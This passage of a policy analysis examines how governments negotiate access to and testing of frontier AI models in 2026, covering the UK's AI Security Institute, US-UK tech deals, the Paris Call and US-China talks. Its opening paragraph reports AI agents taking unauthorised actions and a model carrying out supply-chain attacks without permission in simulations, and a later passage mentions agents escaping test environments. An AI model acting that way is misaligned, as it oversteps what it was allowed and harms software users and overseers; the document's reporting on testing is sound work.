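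The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on companies for access to their models, which could tempt it to avoid displeasing them, but its publications in 2026 are some evidence that it does not. In August its testers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions in its laboratory. On 28 September it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) without permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. But outsiders cannot check what AISI was unable to test. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given access before release, the government declined to give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

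In September 2026, AISI's skill did not guarantee it access to models from companies under another government's legal authority. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release early that month, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* carried a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

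The reports differ on how far the American policy went. A senior US official told Politico that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. If that is true, American testers must have finished testing Astra before AISI tested it. LBC reported that Mythos 5.1 was withheld at the White House's request, whereas the Financial Times had earlier reported only that British officials suspected this. Anthropic declined to comment.

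On 12 October, after the reported American reversal, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited weeks of work with the US government and the companies. But, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported, he also said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's skill had not declined between Astra and Opus 5.5. That skill had given companies a reason to cooperate, but no protection once their own government objected. It may still have helped afterwards, because Britain could lobby for something that American officials and companies also found useful.

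Singapore took the same approach on a smaller scale. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a framework and set of software tools for testing AI systems. In 2023 it and NIST published a mapping between AI Verify and NIST's risk framework, so that a company using one could see how far it had met the other. Singapore could not have required American companies to use its tools, but the mapping made its framework relevant to them. The mapping did not address access to frontier models.

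### The standing to convene

A host chooses the guests, sets the agenda and usually prepares the first draft. Britain did all of this at Bletchley, and as coordinator of the Network it helps decide what the members work on next. It plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. It has also built ties outside the Network's meetings. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to work on security standards that both could recognise and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. In November British and Norwegian ministers committed only to explore closer cooperation, which could include AISI and AI Norway sharing best practice on testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

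A government that convenes talks cannot make up for leverage that the participating countries lack. The countries pressing hardest for worldwide safeguards in September 2026 were mostly ones that use AI but are not home to its leading developers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reporter.gr. President Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any global scheme to control AI. A convener can present a text to a government with that position, but to get the government to sign, it needs one of the other four kinds of leverage or an argument the government finds persuasive.

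### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The United States prefers to deal with partners one at a time. It signed memoranda called Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain on 18 September 2025, Japan on 28 October and South Korea the same week. They covered AI alongside subjects such as quantum computing and, for Britain and Japan, nuclear fusion. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said in Japan that the administration would "reject global governance of AI innovation" and seek bilateral agreements (McKenzie, 2025, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*). None of the three deals is legally binding or commits any money.

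The US agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea each put cooperation between evaluation institutes in the same package as selling AI products. The British text is in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, and the Japanese text is in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*. For South Korea, the table uses the summary in the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*.

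| | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the institutes' partnership | "advancing" | "advancing and refocusing" | "refocusing" |
| Purpose of the partnership | Secure AI innovation | AI innovation, through a secure and trustworthy ecosystem | Innovation in measurement and standards |
| Models and uses to study | Capabilities of the most advanced models | Advanced models and uses in particular sectors, to drive adoption | None named |
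| Staff exchange between institutes | Yes | No | None named |
| Exports | Chips, data centres and models | Hardware, models, software and related standards | Coordinated AI exports |
| Enforcement of technology protection | Not in the AI part | Yes | Yes |
| Start | Alongside progress on a trade deal | On signature | None named |

The British text comes closest to AISI's existing work. It refers to the most advanced models and provides for exchanging staff, which is how testing skill moves between institutes. The Japanese text shifts the institutes towards industry standards and helping companies adopt AI. The word "refocusing" suggests that Washington wanted the partnerships to change direction. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* also uses it for Britain, although the memorandum itself uses only "advancing". In the AI parts of the British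 and Japanese texts, the word "safety" appears only in the name of the Japanese institute. Neither text gives a partner access to an unreleased model or requires anyone to test one.

The strength of this issue linkage varies. The Japanese text covers both exports and institute cooperation, but neither depends on the other. The Korean announcement went further by including a promise to reduce burdens on technology companies and digital platforms, a matter of Korean domestic regulation. During the same presidential visit, Korean Air agreed to buy 103 Boeing aircraft for 36.2 billion dollars, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), but the timing does not show that one agreement was made in exchange for the other. Only the British memorandum contains an explicit condition. Under its third section, it takes effect alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a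 separate trade agreement the two governments had announced in May 2025.

### The suspension of the British deal

The United States used that condition within three months. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported that Kratsios announced on X on 16 December 2025 that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before work on the technology deal could resume. The American statement cited the memorandum's third section, according to China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025). The British government publicly confirmed the suspension by replying that it looked forward to resuming the work quickly.

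The reported causes of the suspension were disputes over trade and regulation, not AI testing. US officials wanted Britain to change its rules on food and industrial goods. They also objected to its digital services tax, a 2 per cent levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Britain had just confirmed in its Budget that it would keep the tax, which raises about £800 million a year. A British official called the suspension "hardball negotiating", according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*.

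Talks restarted in February 2026, but mainly on nuclear energy. Those on AI and quantum computing were not progressing, according to a Financial Times report relayed by RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026). That month, South Korea and the United States agreed to form a working group to implement their own deal, which covers AI among other subjects, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). By late October the British deal had only partly revived. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) found that efforts to settle the digital tax and online safety rules remained stalled, though Britain's new government under Andy Burnham had said it was willing to discuss the tax.

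The institutes kept working together. AISI tested the first Mythos model in April 2026, and in July it and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, while the AI part of the deal was still stalled. AISI lost access to new American models in September, reportedly because US officials asked to test them first. No report links that request to the trade dispute. The suspension may have delayed the planned staff exchange, and neither government has published any results from it.

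The episode is weak evidence that this kind of linkage works. A threat to withdraw cooperation works if losing that cooperation would hurt the other side more than giving way would. Here Washington withheld a memorandum that provided no money, from institutes that could carry on without it, and in return wanted concessions that included changes to a tax worth 800 million pounds a year. Technology companies had announced 31 billion pounds of investment in Britain alongside the deal, which made the package more valuable, but they could abandon those pledges for their own reasons, and some did. The separate American threat of tariffs probably mattered more to British ministers than the memorandum did.

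Washington was also using AI cooperation to get concessions on trade. A government that wanted better testing would have to do the reverse and offer a trade concession in return for access to models or acceptance of results. None of the three deals did that.

### Four accounts of who writes the rules

Political scientists and lawyers have tried to explain why some governments get their way when countries make rules together. Four of their explanations imply different advice on how a government should use its leverage.

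Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) starts from the size of a country's market. A government with a large market loses less by refusing to change its rules, and foreign companies adapt to those rules to reach its customers. Drezner therefore expected effective international regulation when the largest markets, then the United States and the EU, agreed. If smaller states objected, the large ones could form a club and press them to join. If the large markets disagreed, each might recruit allies to a rival standard, as happened with genetically modified food. Where everyone disagreed, governments might sign a "sham" standard that nobody enforced.

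This explains well why the Network has agreed on so little that is binding. The EU wants legal duties for developers and the United States does not, so the members settled on voluntary guidance. Nobody presents the guidance as binding, so it is not a sham. But Drezner's measure of power ranks the EU far above Britain, yet Britain got to test the first Mythos model months before the EU's cybersecurity agency tested any version. Hosting the developers, or being useful to them, counted for more than having more customers.

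In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber asked why states join arrangements that leave them worse off than before. His answer was "go-it-alone power", which states have when they can gain by proceeding without the others and, in doing so, remove the status quo as an option for them. Suppose a country gets 5 units of benefit from the status quo. Two others then form a group that reduces its benefit to 2 if it stays out, and offer it 3 to join. It accepts because 3 is better than 2, even though it ends up 2 units worse off than it was originally. The stronger states have lowered the weaker one's fallback before the talks begin. Gruber applied this to Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement, which followed a deal between Canada and the United States, and to European monetary cooperation.

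Access to models fits this account closely. American developers gave AISI their models under direct agreements until Washington asked them to stop. When access returned in October, Britain was better off than in September, but its access was less secure than in the spring because it now evidently depended on Washington's consent. The case differs from Gruber's account in one respect, since his strong states built institutions that others then joined, whereas Washington has offered its partners separate deals. Common testing methods fit less well still. If two institutes adopt the same token limit, a third can keep using its own, and its results will only be somewhat less comparable with theirs.

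Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book of that title. She argues that the EU can set rules for the world without negotiating, because companies adopt its standards everywhere. In her account, this requires a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, and a willingness to make them strict. The target of the rules must also be unable to escape them by moving elsewhere, which is why rules on consumer goods spread more easily than rules on capital. Making separate versions must also cost a company more than following the strictest rule in all its markets.

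The last condition is doubtful for AI. A frontier model mostly reaches customers as an online service, which its developer can delay or switch off in one country without making a different product. Anthropic separated customers in this way when it first offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. When the June export order required it to exclude foreigners, however, the company shut down two models entirely, which suggests that separating customers is not always practical, though sorting them by nationality is harder than sorting them by location. Bradford's account applies better to the tests themselves, because a developer that has tested one set of weights to satisfy the EU has little reason to run a laxer test on the same weights for everyone else. The EU may therefore find it easier to spread its testing requirements than to gain early access for its own testers.

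In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that countries have more influence over private international standards when their domestic standard-setting system fits the international one. Domestic standard-setters represent each country in the private bodies that write these standards. A country with a single recognised body at the top can tell its companies early about a new proposal, collect their views and present one position. Where many domestic bodies compete, companies hear late and the country lacks a single position. Timing matters because a committee can easily change a first draft but will resist reopening a text it has spent years negotiating.

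They tested this by surveying companies in several industries in the United States and western Europe about two areas of rule-making. They asked managers about the international bodies ISO and IEC for product standards, and about the International Accounting Standards Board for financial reporting. The questions covered how early the companies learned of proposals, whether they tried to influence those proposals, and whether they succeeded.

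The comparison is useful because American institutions differ between product standards and financial reporting. In product standards, hundreds of American organisations compete under loose coordination, while each European country has one national body. European companies reported getting information earlier and having more influence than American ones. In financial reporting, the United States has one dominant body, and the advantage shifted towards American companies. A country's economic size is the same in both areas, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The survey relied on managers' judgement of their own influence, which they may overstate, and it covered only rich countries.

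Of the four, this account best explains the content of the Network's common methods. American product standards are fragmented, but the United States has a single national institute for AI testing, as does Britain. Both had work ready early, including the American document behind the Network's guidance and the British simulated network used on Kimi K3. Other governments seem to have noticed the advantage of starting early. In June 2026, standards bodies from South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada agreed to work together on definitions and testing methods before formal international rules exist (The Korea Times, 2026). But Büthe and Mattli studied companies and private rule-makers, and even a well-organised institute needs access to a model before it can develop methods to standardise.

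A government's best strategy depends on what it wants from the agreement. If it wants to shape the methods, it should be ready before the others have settled on theirs, which even a small country can manage. If it wants access to models, it has to reckon with the kind of power Gruber describes, which belongs mainly to Washington. The market accounts may become more convincing if the EU enforces its rules firmly and developers decide they cannot afford to leave its market. The evidence so far covers only about a year, during which Washington blocked access and restored it within weeks.

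## Choosing partners and a forum

Once a government knows its leverage, it must decide whom to negotiate with. It can make a deal with one other country, join a small group, or go to a body open to every state. Two governments that already share secrets can exchange far more than they would show to 190 others, and they need only each other's consent. But their deal does not bind any other country, including countries where developers are building models that no outsider has tested.

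Political scientists describe a trade-off between the breadth of an agreement's membership and the depth of its commitments. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined depth as how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Even a long and solemn declaration has no depth if it only commits states to what they would have done anyway. Large groups tend to reach shallow agreements because, where every member must consent, the text has to satisfy the least willing one.

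How many partners a government needs depends on what it wants the agreement to cover. Common test methods are easy to share and become more useful as more institutes adopt them, so a broad group makes sense. Access to unreleased models works best among a few governments that trust one another with secrets. To accept another country's test results, a government needs confidence in the laboratory that produced them, which it can build with a handful of partners at a time. Verified limits on untested models need very few signatories, but these must include the United States and China, because a limit that bound neither would leave most frontier development unrestricted.

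### Starting with the willing

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that the trade-off is milder than it looks if the governments that want the most cooperation write the rules and admit others later. The agreement can then be deeper at every stage of its growth than if all the governments wrote the rules together, because the reluctant ones would limit cooperation from the start.

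Suppose seven governments want developers to allow outside testing for 12, 10, 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1 weeks before release. If all seven found the body and it decides by simple majority, they settle on 4 weeks, the middle preference. If a rule needs three quarters of the votes, six of the seven have to agree, and they settle on less than 4 weeks. This is because the government that wants 2 weeks gains nothing from a 4-week rule compared with no rule, assuming it minds two weeks too many as much as two weeks too few.

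Now suppose the three keenest governments start alone, settle on 10 weeks, and write into their charter that any change needs three quarters of the votes. They then admit the other four, one at a time. Five of the seven members would like a shorter period, but they hold only 71 per cent of the votes, so the rule stays at 10 weeks. The same seven governments with the same preferences now have a requirement more than twice as long.

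But the last four governments have to want to join. A government that favours 1 week will accept 10 only if its view of the danger changes, or if membership brings something it values more, such as other members' findings. The founders therefore need a benefit they can withhold from outsiders. Anyone can read the Network's guidance, so governments can get it without accepting an obligation. The Network also has no voting rule that would let its founders protect a demanding standard from later members.

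The European Union grew roughly in this way. Six states founded its forerunners in the 1950s, and later entrants had to accept existing European law before they could vote on changing it. But they wanted access to a large common market, and an AI testing group has nothing comparable to offer yet.

States left outside may also push for a rival treaty instead of waiting to join. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, drafted the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime with help from the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and opened it for signature in 2001. More than 70 countries have joined. India stayed out, partly because it hadn't helped draft the convention. Russia belonged to the Council at the time but never signed, objecting to a clause on access to data stored in another country. It pressed for a UN treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted one in December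 2024. The Budapest Convention remains in force, so there are now two treaties on cybercrime.

China is already arguing against small groups in AI. In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed, under the American-led Pax Silica initiative, a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Asked about it, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA (2026). China could also support a rival testing standard. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and it has its own frontier developers whose models the standard could cover.

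The objection matters most for verified limits, which fail if a leading AI power rejects them. It matters less for common methods, because ten institutes can benefit from comparable results even if an eleventh uses different tests. Founders can also reduce resentment among excluded countries by publishing the conditions for joining and letting outsiders comment on drafts. These steps probably would not persuade China that a standard written by US allies is neutral, but they might persuade countries that have not taken sides.

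### Four efforts in the autumn of 2026

In about two months, governments tried a broad appeal, a partnership between two allies, a mixed group of states and companies, and direct talks between the two leading AI powers. The table uses the list in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) for the broad appeal and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) for the mixed group.

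| | Call for Control | UK-Canada partnership | Paris Call | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September | October | 9 November | Agreed in September, leaders met again on 19 November |
| Led by | Finland and Norway | Britain and Canada | France | Presidents Trump and Xi |
| Joined | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Britain and Canada | Six states, ten companies and four civil society bodies | The United States and China |
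| Notable absentees | The United States, China, Britain, France | The United States | The United States, China, Google, Meta | All other governments |
| On evaluation | Calls for mandatory testing before release | Regular exchanges on methods, with coordinated tests to be explored | A common framework and publication of non-sensitive findings | No announced commitment |
| Since then | UN Secretary-General's support, but no new institution | No coordinated test reported | Three more states on a Dutch list | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions |

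### The Call for Control

Reports differ on how many countries backed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the European Commission. The Finnish presidency's list has 22 names, but one is the Commission's president and two are Finland's president and prime minister, which leaves 20 countries. The President of Finland's Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 20.

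The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

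In almost all of the appeal, the signatories ask others to act. A test becomes mandatory when a legislature or regulator requires it, and the signatories did not promise to pass any law. They also did not say which capabilities would count as a threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that governments would still have to negotiate those details, and that the appeal neither creates an agency nor binds anyone.

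The text has broad but uneven support. Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates joined, which makes the group harder to dismiss as a club of rich Western countries. Half of the Network's ten members also joined: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through the Commission, the EU. Britain and the United States, which have run the most advanced joint tests, did not join, nor did China. The text therefore had little effect on anyone's access to models.

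AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under European AI law and existing laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is probably right that negotiation would be slower, but a European fine would not give Kenya or Singapore a trusted evaluation of a model used there, which was one of the appeal's aims. Governments can also enforce old laws while they negotiate new ones.

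### What two allies can share

The October agreement between Britain and Canada renewed a May 2024 partnership on the science of AI safety. Its most distinctive term is a plan to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that links the two countries with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. An institute that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software cannot post it in a public repository, and would hesitate to send it to twenty governments. Britain and Canada already have channels, security clearances and decades of practice for sharing this kind of material.

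The wording on testing is more cautious. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reported that the two governments will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, but will only explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This requires little change from the two institutes, which already worked together. The planned security standards may matter more to other countries because they could later adopt them.

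Even together, Britain and Canada lack legal authority over the strongest American models. Washington holds that authority, so British and Canadian testers could both lose access to a new model on the same day. A partnership between countries with similar weaknesses saves work and spreads skill, but it adds little to their leverage. This may be why Canada has not relied on its partnership with Britain. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had gathered ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September, and Canada also joined both the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

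### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November, with about 50 participants attending in person or by video. According to ABC Color, it followed up on contacts between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI attended and signed the same declaration as the governments.

The Canadian list has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had also backed the Call for Control. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. ABC Color, citing the French presidency, names those three among the participants. They may have endorsed the declaration late, since Canada noted that the list was open and still changing, or the Dutch government may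 have counted participants as signatories. The Dutch list also omits one of the ten companies on the Canadian list, Japan's Sakana AI. The six states on the Canadian list certainly signed, and Britain and Japan likely did, but their signatures are unconfirmed.

Even the text varies slightly between versions. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification, transparency, incident reporting and risk management as matters that need "tangible and immediate results", but the Canadian version leaves out verification. Officials were apparently still editing the text around the time of the announcement. Including the word created no duty to allow verification, though a one-word difference would matter a great deal in a treaty.

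The Paris Call is more specific about evaluation than the Call for Control is. Policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. They recognised a role for the Network in making methods and results more comparable. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This last promise is the easiest to check, because anyone can look in late 2027, say, to see whether the repository exists and contains comparable reports.

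The developers' own promises are more qualified. The developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build in ways to shut down models under their control. But they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Seven weeks earlier, the leaders who signed the Call for Control had asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access. The wording may have been softened to get the companies to sign. If so, it is an example of the breadth-depth trade-off, but the comparison cannot prove this because the two texts also had different authors and purposes.

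*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French AI safety group CeSIA had complained that the declaration was too weak. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, so a test could reveal a dangerous capability without triggering any agreed response. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency had announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. The article also reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risk but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. A country can hold both positions under the declaration, which leaves each national authority to set or recognise its own safety standards.

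US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign the declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how effective the commitments could be without the United States and China. Three of the largest American AI companies did sign, so the declaration covers more of American AI development than the list of states suggests. But a company's signature would give a British tester little protection if the US government again asked that company to withhold a model.

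### Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Trump also told reporters that he wanted to share little, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and put the American lead at a year or more. A government that believes this sees little to gain from pooling its work with a rival.

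In the second week of November, Bessent nevertheless said the two sides would use the coming talks to work out how to warn each other of AI safety problems and how to share methods for testing advanced systems, according to VOA, which cited Reuters. The channel for warnings was not yet running. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

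Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

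None of these accounts describes an agreement on test methods. Before the summit, Bessent expected the talks to cover sharing them. Neither government announced a result afterward, and the published accounts do not show whether the leaders discussed the subject. Their officials may have discussed it in private. The evidence supports only that Washington and Beijing considered sharing test methods and had not publicly agreed to do so by 20 November.

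In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent for the Shenzhen military agreement by affirming that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers major military operations more generally, but neither government announced a way to check compliance. It also doesn't cover testing civilian models before release, which an evaluation agreement would need to address.

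Test methods would still be a sensible place for two rivals to begin, if they chose them carefully. If Chinese developers had a better test for whether an AI agent will break out of a closed test environment, they might prevent an accident that could harm Americans too. A detailed cyber test would be riskier to share, because it also shows a developer which skills its model still lacks. Washington could share the first kind of test without losing much of its lead. But Bessent was also warning of "dangerous" Chinese models and supporting tighter chip restrictions. Officials on either side who propose sharing anything will have to explain why it does not help the competitor.

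### The universal route

Small groups leave most countries without a say, even though most will use frontier models that others have built. The United Nations offers them two bodies, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

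The panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It resembles the climate panel that reviews published science for governments. It has no laboratory and no right to examine models. Its yearly report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel can also write briefs on particular topics, and it released its first on 21 September, the day Finland and Norway launched their appeal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and the appeal, and urged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

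The experts' cooperation matters because much of the evidence on frontier models is private. If the panel works only from published papers, it will often describe outdated models. Confidential briefings from companies and institutes can keep it more current, but other scientists won't be able to check some of its claims. The Network's institutes could help by publishing results in a form the panel can compare, as the Paris signatories have promised to do.

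An account of the risks that governments accept could change what they are willing to negotiate. They will discount warnings from a rival, but a panel of scientists from many countries, including the United States and China, may be harder to dismiss. That depends on governments trusting the panel, and the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

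The vote also shows the limits of working through the full UN membership. A majority of members can appoint scientists and hold a meeting over American objections, but it cannot compel a developer in California to hand over a model. A General Assembly vote could give the institution proposed in the Call for Control a mandate and a budget. Access, inspectors and verification would need the consent of the countries where the developers and data centres are.

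### The Financial Stability Board as a model

Canada has suggested something between a club and a universal body. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board for AI. When reporters asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading this effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and to Canada's $150 million investment in computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Governments were still discussing the idea. The board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

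The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national authorities that oversee banks and financial markets. It grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 countries set up in 1999. After the 2008 financial crisis, the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, wanted a stronger body that included China, India, Brazil and others. At their London summit in April 2009, they declared that the forum would become the FSB, with a wider membership and mandate. They approved its charter in Pittsburgh that September. No parliament had to ratify the charter, because it creates no legal rights or obligations. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which is owned by central banks, houses the FSB and provides most of its resources.

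Its history only partly supports the argument for starting small. A group of rich countries did begin alone and admit others later, but the forum achieved little before 2008, and its commitments deepened at the same time as its membership grew. The order in which countries joined cannot alone explain this, because the crisis also changed what members were willing to do. Governments had learned that bank failures abroad could damage their own economies.

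A country that joins the Financial Stability Board (FSB) commits to implementing international financial standards and undergoing regular peer reviews. A country review follows an assessment of the country's financial system by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Two or three years after the assessment, officials from other FSB members examine what the country has done about the assessment's main recommendations. They draft a report, representatives of the other members discuss it with the country's officials, and the FSB publishes it. Other reviews compare all the members on one topic, such as bankers' pay.

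The pressure comes first from having to answer to counterparts in other countries, and then from publication. A finance ministry may be embarrassed to explain why it has ignored a recommendation for three years, and domestic critics can cite the published report. The FSB has also put pressure on non-members. In 2011 it published a review of how well jurisdictions cooperated with foreign supervisors, and named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative.

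Peer review can document a member's delay in adopting a rule, but it cannot make the member change its law, fine it for refusing, or close other countries' markets to its banks. For example, in December 2017 the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors, completed reforms to the rules on bank capital, the funds that banks must have to absorb losses. The reforms were planned to start in 2022, but the United States had still not put them into force in 2025. Britain and the EU postponed parts of their own versions, partly so that their banks would not face stricter rules than American ones.

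A technology stability board could copy the legal form quickly. G20 leaders could adopt a short charter, an existing organisation could host a secretariat, and members could agree to publish reviews of one another. China could join on the same terms as the United States, which would address its complaint about closed groups. Reviewers could begin with questions they can answer without secret information, such as whether a country has an institute able to test frontier models, whether its reports follow the Network's guidance, and what its authorities do when testers find a serious risk.

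Two of the FSB's strengths would be harder to copy. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, many of which have legal power over the banks they discuss. Most AI evaluation institutes lack such power over developers, so a board of institutes could agree on a rule that none of its members could impose. Governments would need to send regulators as well, and some have no regulator for frontier AI. The FSB's reviewers can also start from an assessment by the IMF and the World Bank, whose staff visit the country under review and see confidential data. The UN panel could not provide such assessments, because it reviews research and does not inspect countries.

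Members also compete differently in AI than in banking. Governments want their own banks to prosper, but a banking collapse abroad usually hurts them too. In AI, some governments see a rival's progress as a threat in itself, so they may withhold information that would make the review useful, or suspect the reviewers of looking for secrets. The board would work best on dangers that all members fear, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, and worst on judging who has the most capable model.

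### Britain's G20 year

Britain could propose such a body when it chairs the G20 in 2027, with AI at the centre of its plans. At the time of the Paris meeting, the British government said that it wanted to advance international standards and offered AISI's expertise, according to Libnanews, but it has not yet published a proposal on evaluation. The G20 suits the purpose better than most forums because it includes eight of the Network's ten members (the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France and Australia) as well as China, the one leading AI power that the Network lacks. The other two members, Kenya and Singapore, would need invitations.

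The G20 works by consensus, so the host cannot outvote other members. To create a new board, Britain would need the consent of both the United States and China. The American administration rejects global control of AI, and the Chinese government would resist a British or American standard presented as a finished text. By 2009, a financial crisis had persuaded the members that they needed a common body. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed governments but have not produced similar agreement.

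As a smaller step, Britain could ask G20 leaders to invite members to publish annual reports, in a common format, on which frontier models their institutes had tested, by what methods and with what level of access. Governments could leave out sensitive findings, and the request would not require a treaty or a new organisation. It would change little in the first year, but the reports would show which of the governments calling for testing actually test models, and they would give a later board something to review.

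## Drafting across different legal systems

Once governments have chosen their partners, they have to write a text that each of them can carry out under its own law. If they promised to make developers submit models for testing, the European Commission would need little new authority, because it can already order a company to give it access to a model. The British government would need an Act of Parliament to keep the same promise.

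### Who can require an evaluation

The EU has the widest powers. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the current text of the main one, which lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information the office has gathered is not enough to tell whether the developer is obeying the AI Act. The office may also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the separate power to demand information the foundation of the system, because without it the office cannot tell whether a company is meeting its duties.

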